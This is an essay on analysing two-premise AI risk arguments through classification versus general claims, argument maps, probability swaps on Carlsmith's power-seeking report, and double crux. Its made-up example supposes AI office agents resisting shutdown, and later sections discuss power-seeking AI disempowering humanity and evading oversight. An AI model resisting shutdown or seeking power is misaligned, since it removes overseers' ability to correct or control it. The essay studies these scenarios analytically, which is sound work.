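# Finding the crux in two-premise AI risk arguments: is the dispute about the general claim or the classification?

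## The two-premise risk argument and where disagreement with it can lie

Many arguments about AI risk have two premises. The first is a general claim that systems of a certain class fail, with a reason why. The second is that a particular way of building AI produces systems of that class. The conclusion is that building AI this way leads to the failure. People reject such conclusions for quite different reasons, and two critics of the same argument may agree with each other about very little. A defender who doesn't find out a critic's reason can spend a whole debate proving something the critic never doubted.

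With letters in place of the particulars, the argument runs:

- General claim: systems of kind K fail for reason P.
- Classification: approach A builds systems of kind K.
- Conclusion: approach A builds systems that fail for reason P.

This pattern of argument is not specific to AI. Walton and Macagno (2008), in *Reasoning from Classifications and Definitions*, report that the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa calls the same pattern ("All X are Z; Y is an X; therefore Y is Z") argument from definition.

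### A footbridge and an office assistant

Suppose an engineer on a town council objects to a planned footbridge. She says that truss bridges collapse when a single bar cracks, because the load on that bar has no other path to the ground. The planned footbridge is a truss bridge, so she concludes that it will collapse the same way. Here K is the class of truss bridges, P is the lack of a second path for the load, and A is the planned footbridge.

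The next example, also made up, is about AI. A company takes a large language model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it to do office work by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a higher numerical reward. A critic argues that AI agents resist shutdown, because an agent pursues a fixed objective and cannot achieve it once switched off. The critic adds that the company's approach builds AI agents, and concludes that its office assistants will resist shutdown.

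An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. If the general claim covers every K system, both arguments are valid. If every truss bridge collapses when a bar cracks, and the footbridge is a truss bridge, then the footbridge collapses when a bar cracks. In symbols, where the arrow means "if … then" and x is any system: Kx → Px, and Ax → Kx, therefore Ax → Px.

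The argument is valid only if K means the same thing in both premises. Suppose the engineer's evidence concerns bridges that hang their whole load on a lattice of single bars, while the architect wrote "truss" on the drawing because the footbridge has lattice sides, which are decoration on a solid girder. Call these meanings K₁ and K₂. The premises are then K₁x → Px and Ax → K₂x. Both are true, but they don't imply Ax → Px. This error is called equivocation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a starker example: death is life's end, and life's end is happiness, so to be dead is to be happy. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. The footbridge argument would be valid with the added premise that whatever is a truss in the architect's sense is also one in the engineer's, but somebody would have to argue for that premise, and in this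 case it is false.

### Five places to disagree

A critic may reject the general claim by arguing that some truss bridges have stood for years with a cracked bar, or that such bridges do collapse, but for some reason other than P. The second objection matters even though the bridge collapses either way, because the reason determines which other designs share the danger.

A critic may instead reject the classification, and here it matters whether the quarrel is over the facts or over the definition. Walton and Macagno's example is "full employment". If it means that only 5.5 per cent of the population is out of work, the United States qualifies. If it means that every employable adult has a full-time job, the same country in the same year does not. Their scheme for what they call argument from verbal classification keeps the two questions apart. It runs, roughly: this thing fits definition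 D, D is the definition of K, so this thing is a K. In other words, it is the argument that somebody has to give for the classification premise. Three critical questions go with it, here in the letters of the risk argument:

1. What evidence is there that D is an adequate definition of K, when other definitions might leave A's systems out?
2. Is D merely a stipulation, or a biased definition open to doubt?
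3. Do A's systems actually fit D?

Asking about bias can reveal that an argument's wording assumes the point in dispute, which is easy to do by accident. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, because wrongness is part of what people mean by the word. Someone who then argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder has, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection, smuggled in an open question as if it were settled. An AI argument can make the same mistake. If "misaligned system" just means a system that ends up doing what its makers did not want, then the claim that misaligned systems do unwanted things is true by definition. The entire dispute is then about the classification, where it may go unnoticed.

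The two sides can also disagree because K shifts meaning between the premises, even if each side accepts both premises as it reads them. In the office case, the word that shifts is "agent". A product brochure may use it for any software that carries out a long task without much supervision, while the critic's general claim is about systems that pursue a fixed objective. An engineer at the company could accept "agents resist shutdown" in the critic's sense and "we build agents" in the brochure's sense, and then be baffled by the conclusion. Some disputes of this kind are purely verbal, but others involve a real disagreement, and it takes a separate test to tell which.

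People can also disagree about a premise that nobody has stated. The footbridge argument concludes that the bridge will collapse if a bar cracks, but the council wants to know whether to build it. The case against building also requires that a bar is likely to crack, that inspectors will not find the crack in time, and that the town has a better way across the river. AI risk arguments very often depend on an unstated premise about timing. A person can accept that agents resist shutdown and that the company builds agents, and still think developers will find a remedy before the assistants have enough access to do serious harm. That person accepts everything the argument states but rejects the conclusion its author intended. Drawing an argument map is one way to reveal such premises.

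Finally, a critic may refute a premise without changing the defender's mind, because the defender has a separate reason for the conclusion. The engineer learns that the lattice is decorative and withdraws her objection about cracked bars, but she still opposes the bridge because the river is washing away the ground under its foundations. Her position is consistent. Inferring "it will not fail" from "it is not a K, and K systems fail" is the formal fallacy of denying the antecedent, since things that are not K can fail too. The critic of the office assistants might likewise lose the argument about shutdown and still worry about thieves using the assistants to steal passwords.

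### How strong is the general claim?

People usually state general claims without "all", as in "truss bridges collapse" or "agents resist shutdown". Linguists use the term "generic" for a sentence that generalises about a kind without saying how many of its members are covered. The stock example is "birds fly", which seems true even though, as Cohen (2022) points out in *Genericity*, penguins don't. Generics don't simply mean "most" either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are.

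"K systems fail" can be read as at least three claims of different strength: all K systems fail, most do, or K systems fail unless something prevents it. The two-premise argument is strictly valid only on the first reading, which is also the easiest to refute because a single K system that works disproves it.

When the general premise uses "most", both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Suppose that, if a bar cracked, ninety of a hundred truss footbridges would collapse and the other ten would stand because their bars are doubled. Someone who knows only that the town's design is a truss should put the chance of collapse at 90 per cent, but someone who also knows that it has doubled bars should put it at zero. The 90 per cent figure is right for a truss about which nothing else is known, but it no longer applies once a relevant difference comes to light.

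"Unless something prevents it" describes a mechanism, not how often the outcome occurs. Milk on a hot stove boils over unless someone turns down the heat, and this is true even though most pans of milk never boil over, because someone does turn it down. A survey finding that few K systems fail is therefore evidence against the "most" version of the claim, but may not be evidence against the "unless" version. If today's office assistants shut down without resisting, a critic who meant "unless" can reply that the assistants' training prevents the resistance, but must then explain why that prevention would stop working.

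This reading is close to one family of philosophical theories, on which "dogs have four legs" means that any given dog would have four legs if things went as normally as possible for it. Given that Fido is a dog, it is reasonable to conclude that he has four legs, and to withdraw that conclusion on hearing about his accident. Philosophers call such an inference defeasible. The usual example in the literature on reasoning with exceptions is Tweety, who appears in *Know your exceptions* as a bird who does not fly because she is a penguin. "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" are both still true, but they no longer justify concluding that Tweety flies. Likewise, if the general claim about K systems is weaker than "all", an atypical K system can be an exception to it without making either premise false.

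The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made room for such exceptions in the layout of arguments he proposed in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so presumably he is a British subject (the claim). The warrant for this step is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. An "unless" clause lists circumstances in which the warrant does not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners. In a risk argument, the classification supplies the data and the general claim is the warrant. Toulmin's layout is useful here mostly because it includes an "unless" clause, which the two-premise form lacks.

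The three strengths cause more trouble because speakers and listeners do not seem to settle on the same one. In studies by the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who were told what share of an unfamiliar animal kind had some property were often willing to assert the generic when the share was 50, 30 or even 10 per cent. Other people, who heard only the generic and had to guess the share, gave very high figures, often 100 per cent. If the same holds for claims about risk, a speaker can say "K systems fail" because of a few striking failures, and an audience can take it to mean that practically all of them do.

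Readers also differ in how broadly they interpret generic claims. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people rate how widely one-sentence research findings applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For findings in generic form, psychologists' ratings were about a third of a point lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about half a point lower. The gaps are modest, and the findings were about medicine and psychology, but a general audience will probably read a specialist's claim that "agents resist shutdown" more broadly than the specialist intended.

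It is less clear whether danger makes this worse. Earlier researchers argued that people accept a generic on weaker evidence when the property is threatening, and *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* supports this with three preregistered experiments, in which the effect was strongest for rare properties. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable*. They showed 175 students tables of how many members of invented alien groups had some feature and asked how justifiable a generic about the group would be. The share of the group with the feature explained about two-thirds of the variation in the answers. Danger made a small difference, and only when roughly half the group had the feature. However, the students saw exact numbers, which people arguing about future AI systems don't have.

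### Atypical members and the noncentral fallacy

In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the name "noncentral fallacy" to arguments that exploit an atypical member of a category. In his example, someone opposes a statue of Martin Luther King Jr. because King was a criminal. Strictly speaking he was, since he knowingly broke a law against peaceful protest. But people dislike criminals because the typical criminal is a mugger or a bank robber, greedy and a danger to the innocent, and King was neither greedy nor dangerous. Alexander thinks it is a trap to reply that King was no criminal, because the argument then becomes about whether he broke the law, which he did.

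Alexander was writing about emotional reactions, and a risk argument is about predictions, but in both, someone can wrongly assume that an unusual K has a property of the typical K because they share a label. Someone who defends the footbridge by insisting that it "isn't really a truss" makes the same mistake as King's defender. It would be far better to answer that it is a truss with doubled bars.

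However, objecting that a case is "noncentral" does not by itself refute the argument. *Defending the non central fallacy*, a reply to Alexander, argues that the critic must show not only that an argument fits the pattern of a fallacy, but also that it loses its force once laid out that way. The office assistant may differ from the agents of theory in many ways, such as being polite and mostly writing emails, but these differences don't help the company's case unless the assistant also lacks whatever makes agents resist shutdown.

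### The relevant feature

The relevant feature of a kind is the property that reason P depends on. In the engineer's trusses, this is the single path for the load, and in the critic's agents, it is the pursuit of a fixed objective. Once we name this feature, we can restate the argument without K as "systems with this feature fail for reason P, and approach A builds systems with this feature."

It is often more useful to ask whether A's systems have the relevant feature than whether they are "a K". The council could argue at length about the word "truss", but an engineer can work out whether the load has a second path by deleting one bar from a computer model of the bridge and calculating whether the rest holds. Asking about the feature also covers atypical cases, since the argument then applies to any type of bridge with a single load path and excludes a truss with doubled bars.

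Walton and Macagno quote a television exchange in which this happens. The Reverend Barry Lynn complains that the head of a government department is holding a daily "religious ritual". The interviewer objects that "ritual" is a loaded term. Lynn concedes the point at once, but says that the session does include a prayer. His complaint never depended on the word "ritual", and the two men can check whether the session includes a prayer.

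The label is useful when the relevant feature is unknown. If six bridges by one builder have fallen and nobody knows why, "built by that firm" is the best warning available. The feature can also be harder to establish than the label. Engineers can routinely calculate load paths, but nobody has a comparably routine way to determine whether a trained network pursues a fixed objective. Even then, asking about the feature instead of the label helps, because the two sides at least learn what evidence they are missing.

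### Cruxes

Someone may dispute a premise even if their view of the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The beliefs that matter for changing a person's mind are cruxes, which are beliefs that, if changed, would change the person's view of the conclusion. *Double Crux*, a page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this vocabulary developed, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there are none. Either would change sides if persuaded about the crocodiles, so the crocodiles are a crux for both. The term "double crux" refers both to a shared crux like this and to the technique for finding one.

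Whether a premise is a crux depends on the person. One councillor may deny that the footbridge is a truss, but would vote against it if someone proved that it was. Her neighbour also denies it, but he would vote for the bridge in any case because he trusts the inspectors to find a crack in time. The classification is a crux only for her, so the architect's drawings could change her vote but not his. People do not always know their own cruxes. In *Double Crux*, Sabien imagines someone who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften differences of wealth. Shown good evidence that dress codes do neither, this person may drop the view or may discover other, unstated reasons for it.

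## Separating the premises with an argument map

An argument map is a diagram of the claims in an argument, with lines showing which claims support or oppose others and which support a conclusion only in combination. People can object to an argument in general terms in conversation, but to put the objection on a map they have to decide which claim it disputes.

### Drawing the map

An argument map starts with the conclusion the arguer actually cares about. The critic who argues that a company's office assistants will resist shutdown wants the company to delay the release. "The company should delay the release" therefore goes at the top of the map, and "the assistants will resist shutdown" goes underneath as a reason for it.

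The two premises go next, below the claim about shutdown. They form one reason, because "AI agents resist shutdown" doesn't support a conclusion about this company unless the company builds agents. A bracket joins the two premises, and a single line runs up from the bracket. Two claims belong in one bracket if neither supports the conclusion when the other is false. The critic's worry about stolen passwords doesn't depend on the shutdown argument, so it gets its own line to the top.

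Objections are harder to place on the map than they look. Suppose an engineer at the company points out that last year's assistants shut down whenever anyone told them to. This counts against the general claim only if those assistants were agents in the critic's sense, which also has to be established. If the engineer says instead that the assistant drops its goal at the end of every task, the objection is to the classification. A complaint that the critic and the product brochure mean different things by "agent" belongs on the bracket, because it denies that the two premises connect without disputing either one.

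To find unstated premises, go through the lines one at a time and ask how the lower claims could be true and the upper one false. For the office assistants, this brings out the critic's assumptions about remedies and access, and both go on the map. Finally, both people mark every claim. The finished map might look like this:

- The company should delay the release. (Critic accepts, engineer rejects.)
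  - Linked reason:
    - The assistants will resist shutdown. (Critic accepts, engineer rejects.)
      - Linked reason:
        - General claim: AI agents resist shutdown, because they pursue a fixed objective. (Both accept.)
        - Classification: the company's training builds AI agents. (Critic accepts, engineer rejects.)
          - Objection: the assistant drops its goal after each task. (Critic unsure, engineer accepts.)
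    - Unstated: nobody will find a remedy before the release. (Critic accepts, engineer unsure.)
    - Unstated: the assistants will have access to important systems. (Both accept.)
  - Separate reason: thieves will use the assistants to steal passwords. (Critic accepts, engineer unsure.)

These two people can stop discussing whether agents resist shutdown. They should find out what happens to the assistant's goal between tasks.

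Some evidence suggests that practice at mapping improves reasoning. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, followed undergraduates through a twelve-week seminar in which they mapped passages from philosophy papers. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, these students improved more than a control group did, by 0.71 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Markers who did not know which students had taken the seminar also scored seminar students' essays 0.87 of a standard deviation higher (0.26 to 1.48) than those of students from a parallel lecture course. These are big effects for one term's teaching, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and the individual feedback students received every week may account for much of the improvement.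 The study measured how well individuals analyse arguments and did not test whether a map helps two opponents find their disagreement faster.

### Putting numbers on the premises

Marks of "accept" and "reject" don't reveal how much each disagreement matters. For that, the two sides can give probabilities. The rule for combining them, in which P( ) stands for "the probability of" and "fail" for the failure in the conclusion, is:

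P(fail) = P(fail | K) × P(K) + P(fail | not K) × P(not K)

The bar means "given that". P(fail | K) measures how strongly someone holds the general claim, and P(K) measures how strongly they hold the classification. The second half of the formula covers failure by systems that are not K, which the two-premise argument leaves out.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a new way of building AI. Ana thinks K systems fail with probability 0.9 and that this approach builds K systems with probability 0.8. Ben's figures are 0.8 and 0.1. Both assume for now that nothing outside K fails. Ana's probability that a system built this way fails is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and Ben's is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, a gap of 0.64.

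If Ben adopts Ana's number for the general claim and keeps his own for the classification, his estimate rises from 0.08 to 0.09. If he instead adopts only her number for the classification, it rises to 0.64. Ana would therefore barely change his estimate by convincing him that K systems are slightly more dangerous than he thinks.

The exact size of each effect depends on which number Ben changes first. Changing the classification first moves him by 0.56, from 0.08 to 0.64. If he has already accepted the general claim, the same change moves him by 0.63, from 0.09 to 0.72. The average over the two orders is 0.595, so the classification explains 0.595 of the 0.64 gap, or 93 per cent. The general claim explains the other 0.045. (Game theorists use the same kind of averaging, under the name of the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among the people who earned it.)

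Next, suppose both put the probability of failure outside K at 0.5. Ana's total rises to 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82, and Ben's to 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.53. The gap shrinks to 0.29, although neither has changed their mind about either premise. The general claim still accounts for 0.045 of the gap, but the classification now accounts for only 0.245.

The classification matters less because learning that a system is a K raises the estimated risk only to the extent that K systems are more dangerous than the alternatives. When the alternatives carried no risk, learning that the approach builds K systems would have raised Ben's estimate from 0 to 0.8. Now it would raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. If the alternatives were exactly as dangerous as K systems, Ana and Ben would not need to settle the classification.

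People who assign different probabilities may still agree about what to do. Suppose Ana and Ben would each oppose the approach if they thought failure was more likely than not. In the first version of the example, the classification is a crux for both, because adopting the other's figure for it would move each person's probability of failure across 0.5. In the second version, both already oppose the approach, so neither premise is a crux for either of them, even though they disagree about K.

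### Carlsmith's six premises and his reviewers

The same calculation works on published numbers. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives a probability for each, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand what they would gain by having power over people. Call them strategic planners. In abbreviated form, the premises and Carlsmith's own probabilities are:

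1. It will be possible and affordable to build strategic planners (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in such ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
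5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95 per cent).

These multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith published the report in 2021 and a year later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

If K is strategic planners, the first two premises roughly correspond to the classification, and the other four make up the general claim. The match is imperfect, because a strong incentive to build something doesn't guarantee that anyone builds it, but it is close enough to help find where the report's reviewers disagree.

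Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, asked about a dozen people to review a draft, and most of them assigned their own probabilities to his premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was among the most worried reviewers, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, was among the least worried. The last two columns of the table show the result of swapping the probability for a single premise. All figures are percentages.

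| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo's total with Garfinkel's figure | Garfinkel's total with Kokotajlo's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 77 | 30 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 2. Incentives | 90 | 80 | 39 | 0.5 |
| 3. Harder to make safe | 75 | 15 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 4. Large-scale damage | 90 | 50 | 24 | 0.7 |
| 5. Loss of power | 95 | 30 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98 | 75 | 33 | 0.5 |
| All six multiplied | 44 | 0.4 | | |

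When the estimates are grouped under the two premises, Kokotajlo's come to 0.69 for the classification and 0.63 for the general claim, and Garfinkel's to 0.24 and 0.017. Garfinkel's total would rise from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent if he adopted Kokotajlo's estimate for the classification, and to 15 per cent if he instead adopted the one for the general claim. Averaged over the two orders in which the estimates can be swapped, the general claim explains about two-thirds of the gap. Garfinkel's written objections are consistent with this. Although he expected strategic planners to arrive later, he also thought it might turn out to be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he doubted the report's version of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as power.

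Kokotajlo and Garfinkel differ most on the third premise. If Kokotajlo accepted Garfinkel's figure for it, his total would fall from 44 to 9 per cent, which might well change his view of what to do. Garfinkel's total would rise only to 2 per cent if he accepted Kokotajlo's figure. When several premises in a long argument have low probabilities, raising one of them leaves the total low, so someone like Garfinkel would have to change his mind about three or four before the conclusion moved much. He could consistently concede premise 3 and be hardly more worried, though an opponent might suspect him of stubbornness.

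Two people can also reach the same overall probability for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both ended at around 2 per cent. Wallace gave strategic planners only a 10 per cent chance of being feasible by 2070, but he took the danger seriously if people were going to build them. The engineer put feasibility at 90 per cent and large-scale damage at 10 per cent, expecting smaller accidents to lead people to correct the problem in time. An argument that changed one person's estimate might not change the other's. Someone who combined Wallace's general claim with the engineer's classification would put the risk at nearly 10 per cent.

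There are two reasons to be cautious about the numbers behind these results. First, Carlsmith warns that the premises are imprecise enough that people who disagree about one may have different things in mind. Several reviewers, including Garfinkel, asked for a clearer account of planning, or of what it means for a system to be strategically aware. If he and Kokotajlo pictured different systems, part of their apparent disagreement is verbal. Second, Kokotajlo gave an overall probability of 65 per cent, which is 21 points higher than the 44 per cent his premises imply. The swap explains the gap between the two products, but not those 21 points.

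### The objection to multiplying many premises

Those 21 points raise a general objection to estimating risk this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the view that AI is likely to be catastrophic, has called the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith gives three versions of the objection. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones probabilities that are too low. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the total. And the conclusion might come true even if some of the premises are false.

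In the second version, for example, someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent probability cannot get a product above 73 per cent with three premises, or 53 per cent with six, however strong the evidence.

Carlsmith replies that using few premises has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also reworked the argument with three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The match is weak evidence, as he more or less admits, because he already knew the answer he usually got and had tried to make his numbers consistent.

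Another reviewer, Nate Soares, provides a better check. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but considers that figure much too low. He also objected to long chains of premises, and used three that nearly match Carlsmith's short version. He gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. Both estimates use the same number of premises, so that number can't explain the gap between 5 and 77 per cent. The two men disagree most about what happens once strategic planners are feasible. Soares expected the rest of the world to respond so incompetently that people could fail at alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, even if it isn't very hard.

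Carlsmith accepts the third version of the objection. The product of his premises' probabilities is a lower bound because it leaves out P(fail | not K) × P(not K). For example, systems that aren't strategic planners might also seek power. He adds only a percentage point or two for such cases. A reader who would add thirty points disagrees with him about something that isn't among his premises.

### What the published maps let a reader locate

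Several groups have mapped the whole debate, and their maps show different disagreements. Of the four discussed here, the earliest, from *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), is the best at showing disputes over classification. It is a diagram of yes-or-no questions joined by arrows. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental work, will be best described as a single agent pursuing goals. Cottier and Shah call this a strong crux. People who answer yes tend to expect failures that nobody notices in time and to want something close to mathematical proof of safety, while those who answer no can hope to correct mistakes as they go.

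Other questions on the diagram distinguish between reasons for answering yes. Developers may build agents on purpose because agents are more useful, or agents may emerge by accident from something else. Somebody who doubts the first possibility can still accept the second. Arrows marked "defer" are for readers who think a question is too unclear to answer yet. Cottier and Shah note that some people take this view of agency.

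The general claim is harder to find. Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis (that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal). Someone from outside the field who rejects that thesis won't find it in the diagram. The diagram also has no numbers, and its arrows stand for evidence and loose connections, so it shows that two questions are related but not how much one matters to the other.

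The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended this diagram after a literature review and discussions with experts, and put it into software that can take probabilities. It adds the analogies and general expectations about AI that people start from, which the 2019 map left out. It then covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, including one spread over many systems, none of which is an agent, and how abruptly capabilities might improve. This is useful when two people want to know why they disagree about the classification. One may be reasoning from human evolution and the other from the history of engineering. The drawback is that a map with so many questions has a great many possible cruxes, and people can't use it to tell which ones matter until they fill in their own probabilities.

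It also helps to check the vocabulary before comparing positions across maps. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* matches the terms that more than a dozen authors use for related claims, with a warning that the matches are close but not exact.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) has the simplest structure of the four maps. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper lists four ways for humanity to survive. In two of them the first premise fails, because the science proves too hard ("technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research ("cultural plateau"). In the other two the second premise fails, because the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity ("alignment") or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). Optimists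 have to say which of these they are counting on, and their answer determines which premise is in dispute.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of success gets a 6.25 per cent probability of destruction. Two of their invented characters make a good test of the swap. The "alignment fan" gives the four stories, in the order above, a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of success, which makes the probability of destruction 22 per cent. The "cultural plateau fan" gives them 5, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, which makes it 48 per cent.

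The two characters disagree about whether humanity will ban the research, as their names suggest, but this has little to do with the gap between their overall estimates of the risk. Taking both kinds of plateau into account, the first puts the chance of extremely powerful AI at 72 per cent and the second at 67 per cent. If such systems arrive, the first thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they destroy humanity, and the second thinks there is a 72 per cent chance. The second premise explains more than the whole gap, since the small difference on the first premise narrows it. This example suggests that people's favourite hope is a poor guide to where they disagree with someone else.

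In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc explicitly disputes the map's second premise. He argues that conflicting goals don't imply destruction, since nation-states often have conflicting goals and mostly don't destroy one another. Instrumental convergence doesn't rescue the premise, in his view, because it doesn't establish how much power a system will want or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc says the conclusion requires the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power even if it means destroying humanity is the best way for a system to get what it wants overall.

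In reply, Cappelen and colleagues point out that states deter each other only while their strength is comparable, and that their own argument covers thousands of years. They also say they never meant to prove that alignment will fail, only to lower the probability that it succeeds. Their second premise is that extremely powerful systems *will* destroy humanity, but they defend only the claim that there is an appreciable chance of it. Svarc could accept much of this weaker claim, so the dispute is smaller than it first appears. The two sides still disagree about how far these considerations should reduce an optimist's confidence.

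Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, questions whether the list is complete. He describes futures with many superhuman AI systems. In Cappelen and colleagues' summary, aligned systems keep the misaligned ones in check in some of these futures. Such a future involves neither a plateau nor human oversight, so the list leaves it out. Every omitted way of surviving makes the estimate of destruction too high, so Dung treats the method as giving an upper bound. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's has the opposite fault, because every omitted way of failing makes the estimate too low. Dung recommends using both methods. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, although they doubt that they have missed much. They argue that someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party will usually have listed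 the real one. The analogy seems too reassuring, because people have experience with parties but have never seen a civilisation live alongside superhuman AI.

The newest map does the swapping automatically. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, May 2026) presents an interactive tree that a team built at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work together on research projects. Each branch uses the formula given above, with a set of possible futures in place of K. Two people enter their probabilities, and for each probability the site calculates how far either person's total would move towards the other's if they adopted the other's figure for it alone. In Herrington's example, two people put the chance of catastrophe from a world of many AI systems at 10 and 15 per cent. Adopting the other's figure would move the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points and the second's by 2.4.

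Such a tool can only find cruxes among the branches that somebody drew. This one splits the future by whether AI makes catastrophe more likely, whether the danger comes from one system or several, and, for a single system, whether it has an internal model of the catastrophe and expects it to happen. Commenters on the post saw little use in the last two questions and wanted others, such as how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will act. Herrington replied that any structure meant for everyone will have parts that are meaningless to some people and essential to others. But the largest difference between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, over how hard it is to make strategic planners safe, has no branch of its own. It would affect several of the probabilities, and the site would report a disagreement about single-system catastrophes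 without showing the cause. The site's ready-made worldviews of well-known people also need care, because an AI model estimated them from public statements and those people have not endorsed them.

One participant in the project came to doubt trees of this kind. An earlier version had a dozen or so boxes on what AI systems can do and only two on the world around them. The participant thought this was typical of arguments about AI risk, in which people concentrate on the agent and neglect whether institutions can repair damage as fast as it occurs. The participant also objected that the boxes mixed checkable facts, forecasts and matters of definition, and that a probability for a matter of definition is only an intuition in the form of a number. The example given was the claim that sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals. Once people agree on what "capable" and "instrumental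 goal" mean, this claim could turn out to be false, so it isn't purely a matter of definition. Until they agree, though, two people who enter 90 and 20 per cent may be answering different questions, and the site will still show them a crux.

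## Finding a statement that would change both minds: double crux

An argument map shows which claims two people dispute, but not whether settling any of them would change either person's mind. To find that out, they have to question each other, and double crux is a technique for doing so. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, published its account of the technique around the end of 2016.

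### The technique as CFAR published it

Suppose two people disagree about a statement S, such as "middle school students should wear uniforms". They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both. The person who believes S would drop it if B turned out to be false, and the other would accept S if B turned out to be true. In this example, which comes from CFAR, B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes.

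If the search succeeds, both people agree that S is true if B is true, and false if B is false. Sabien, who wrote CFAR's account and a later handbook chapter, considers this a success even if nobody ever settles whether B is true, because they now agree on what S depends on.

The two conditionals together mean that B is true exactly when S is, so S itself is technically a double crux for any disagreement about S, though a useless one. B helps only if it is more concrete than S and easier to check. If the first B that the two people find is still too vague, they can treat it as the new S and search again until they reach something they can look up or test.

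CFAR lists four preconditions for double crux. Each person has to be able to think "I might be the one who is wrong". Each has to assume that the other came to their view for reasons, not through stupidity or malice. Both have to believe that the question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it in practice. And both need some curiosity, at least about how the other person sees the subject. In what CFAR calls the strong version, both people know the technique and have agreed to use it. In the weak version, only one does, and an angry opponent may see a question about their reasons as a trap. In that case, CFAR advises going first by saying what would change your own mind.

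The technique has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60 per cent against 90.
2. Make it concrete, by defining terms and choosing a specific case. "Steve should have said hello when he got off the lift yesterday" is easier to discuss than "Steve should be more sociable".
3. Look for cruxes, ideally alone at first, and then compare lists.
4. Imagine B settled each way, and notice whether you really would change your mind about S.
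5. Repeat.

CFAR admits that it cannot fully explain how to do the third step. If the search fails and only one person has clear cruxes, CFAR says the two can work on those. If each has something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough to support their view, it advises them to say so and carry on as best they can.

### Three kinds of opponent

In a two-premise risk argument, S is the conclusion that approach A builds systems that fail for reason P. A believer who accepts both premises and knows of no other reason to expect A's systems to fail would drop S if she stopped accepting either premise, so both are cruxes for her. Whether she shares a crux with her opponent depends on what the opponent rejects.

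Someone who rejects only the classification already thinks that K systems fail. If he learned that A builds them, he would accept the conclusion, so the classification is a double crux. By the same reasoning, the general claim is the double crux for someone who rejects only that claim.

If an opponent firmly rejects both premises, neither is a double crux, because accepting one would not change his mind about the conclusion. For example, if the believer persuades him that A builds K systems, he will still think K systems are safe. The statement "both premises are true" is a double crux, but it only restates the argument.

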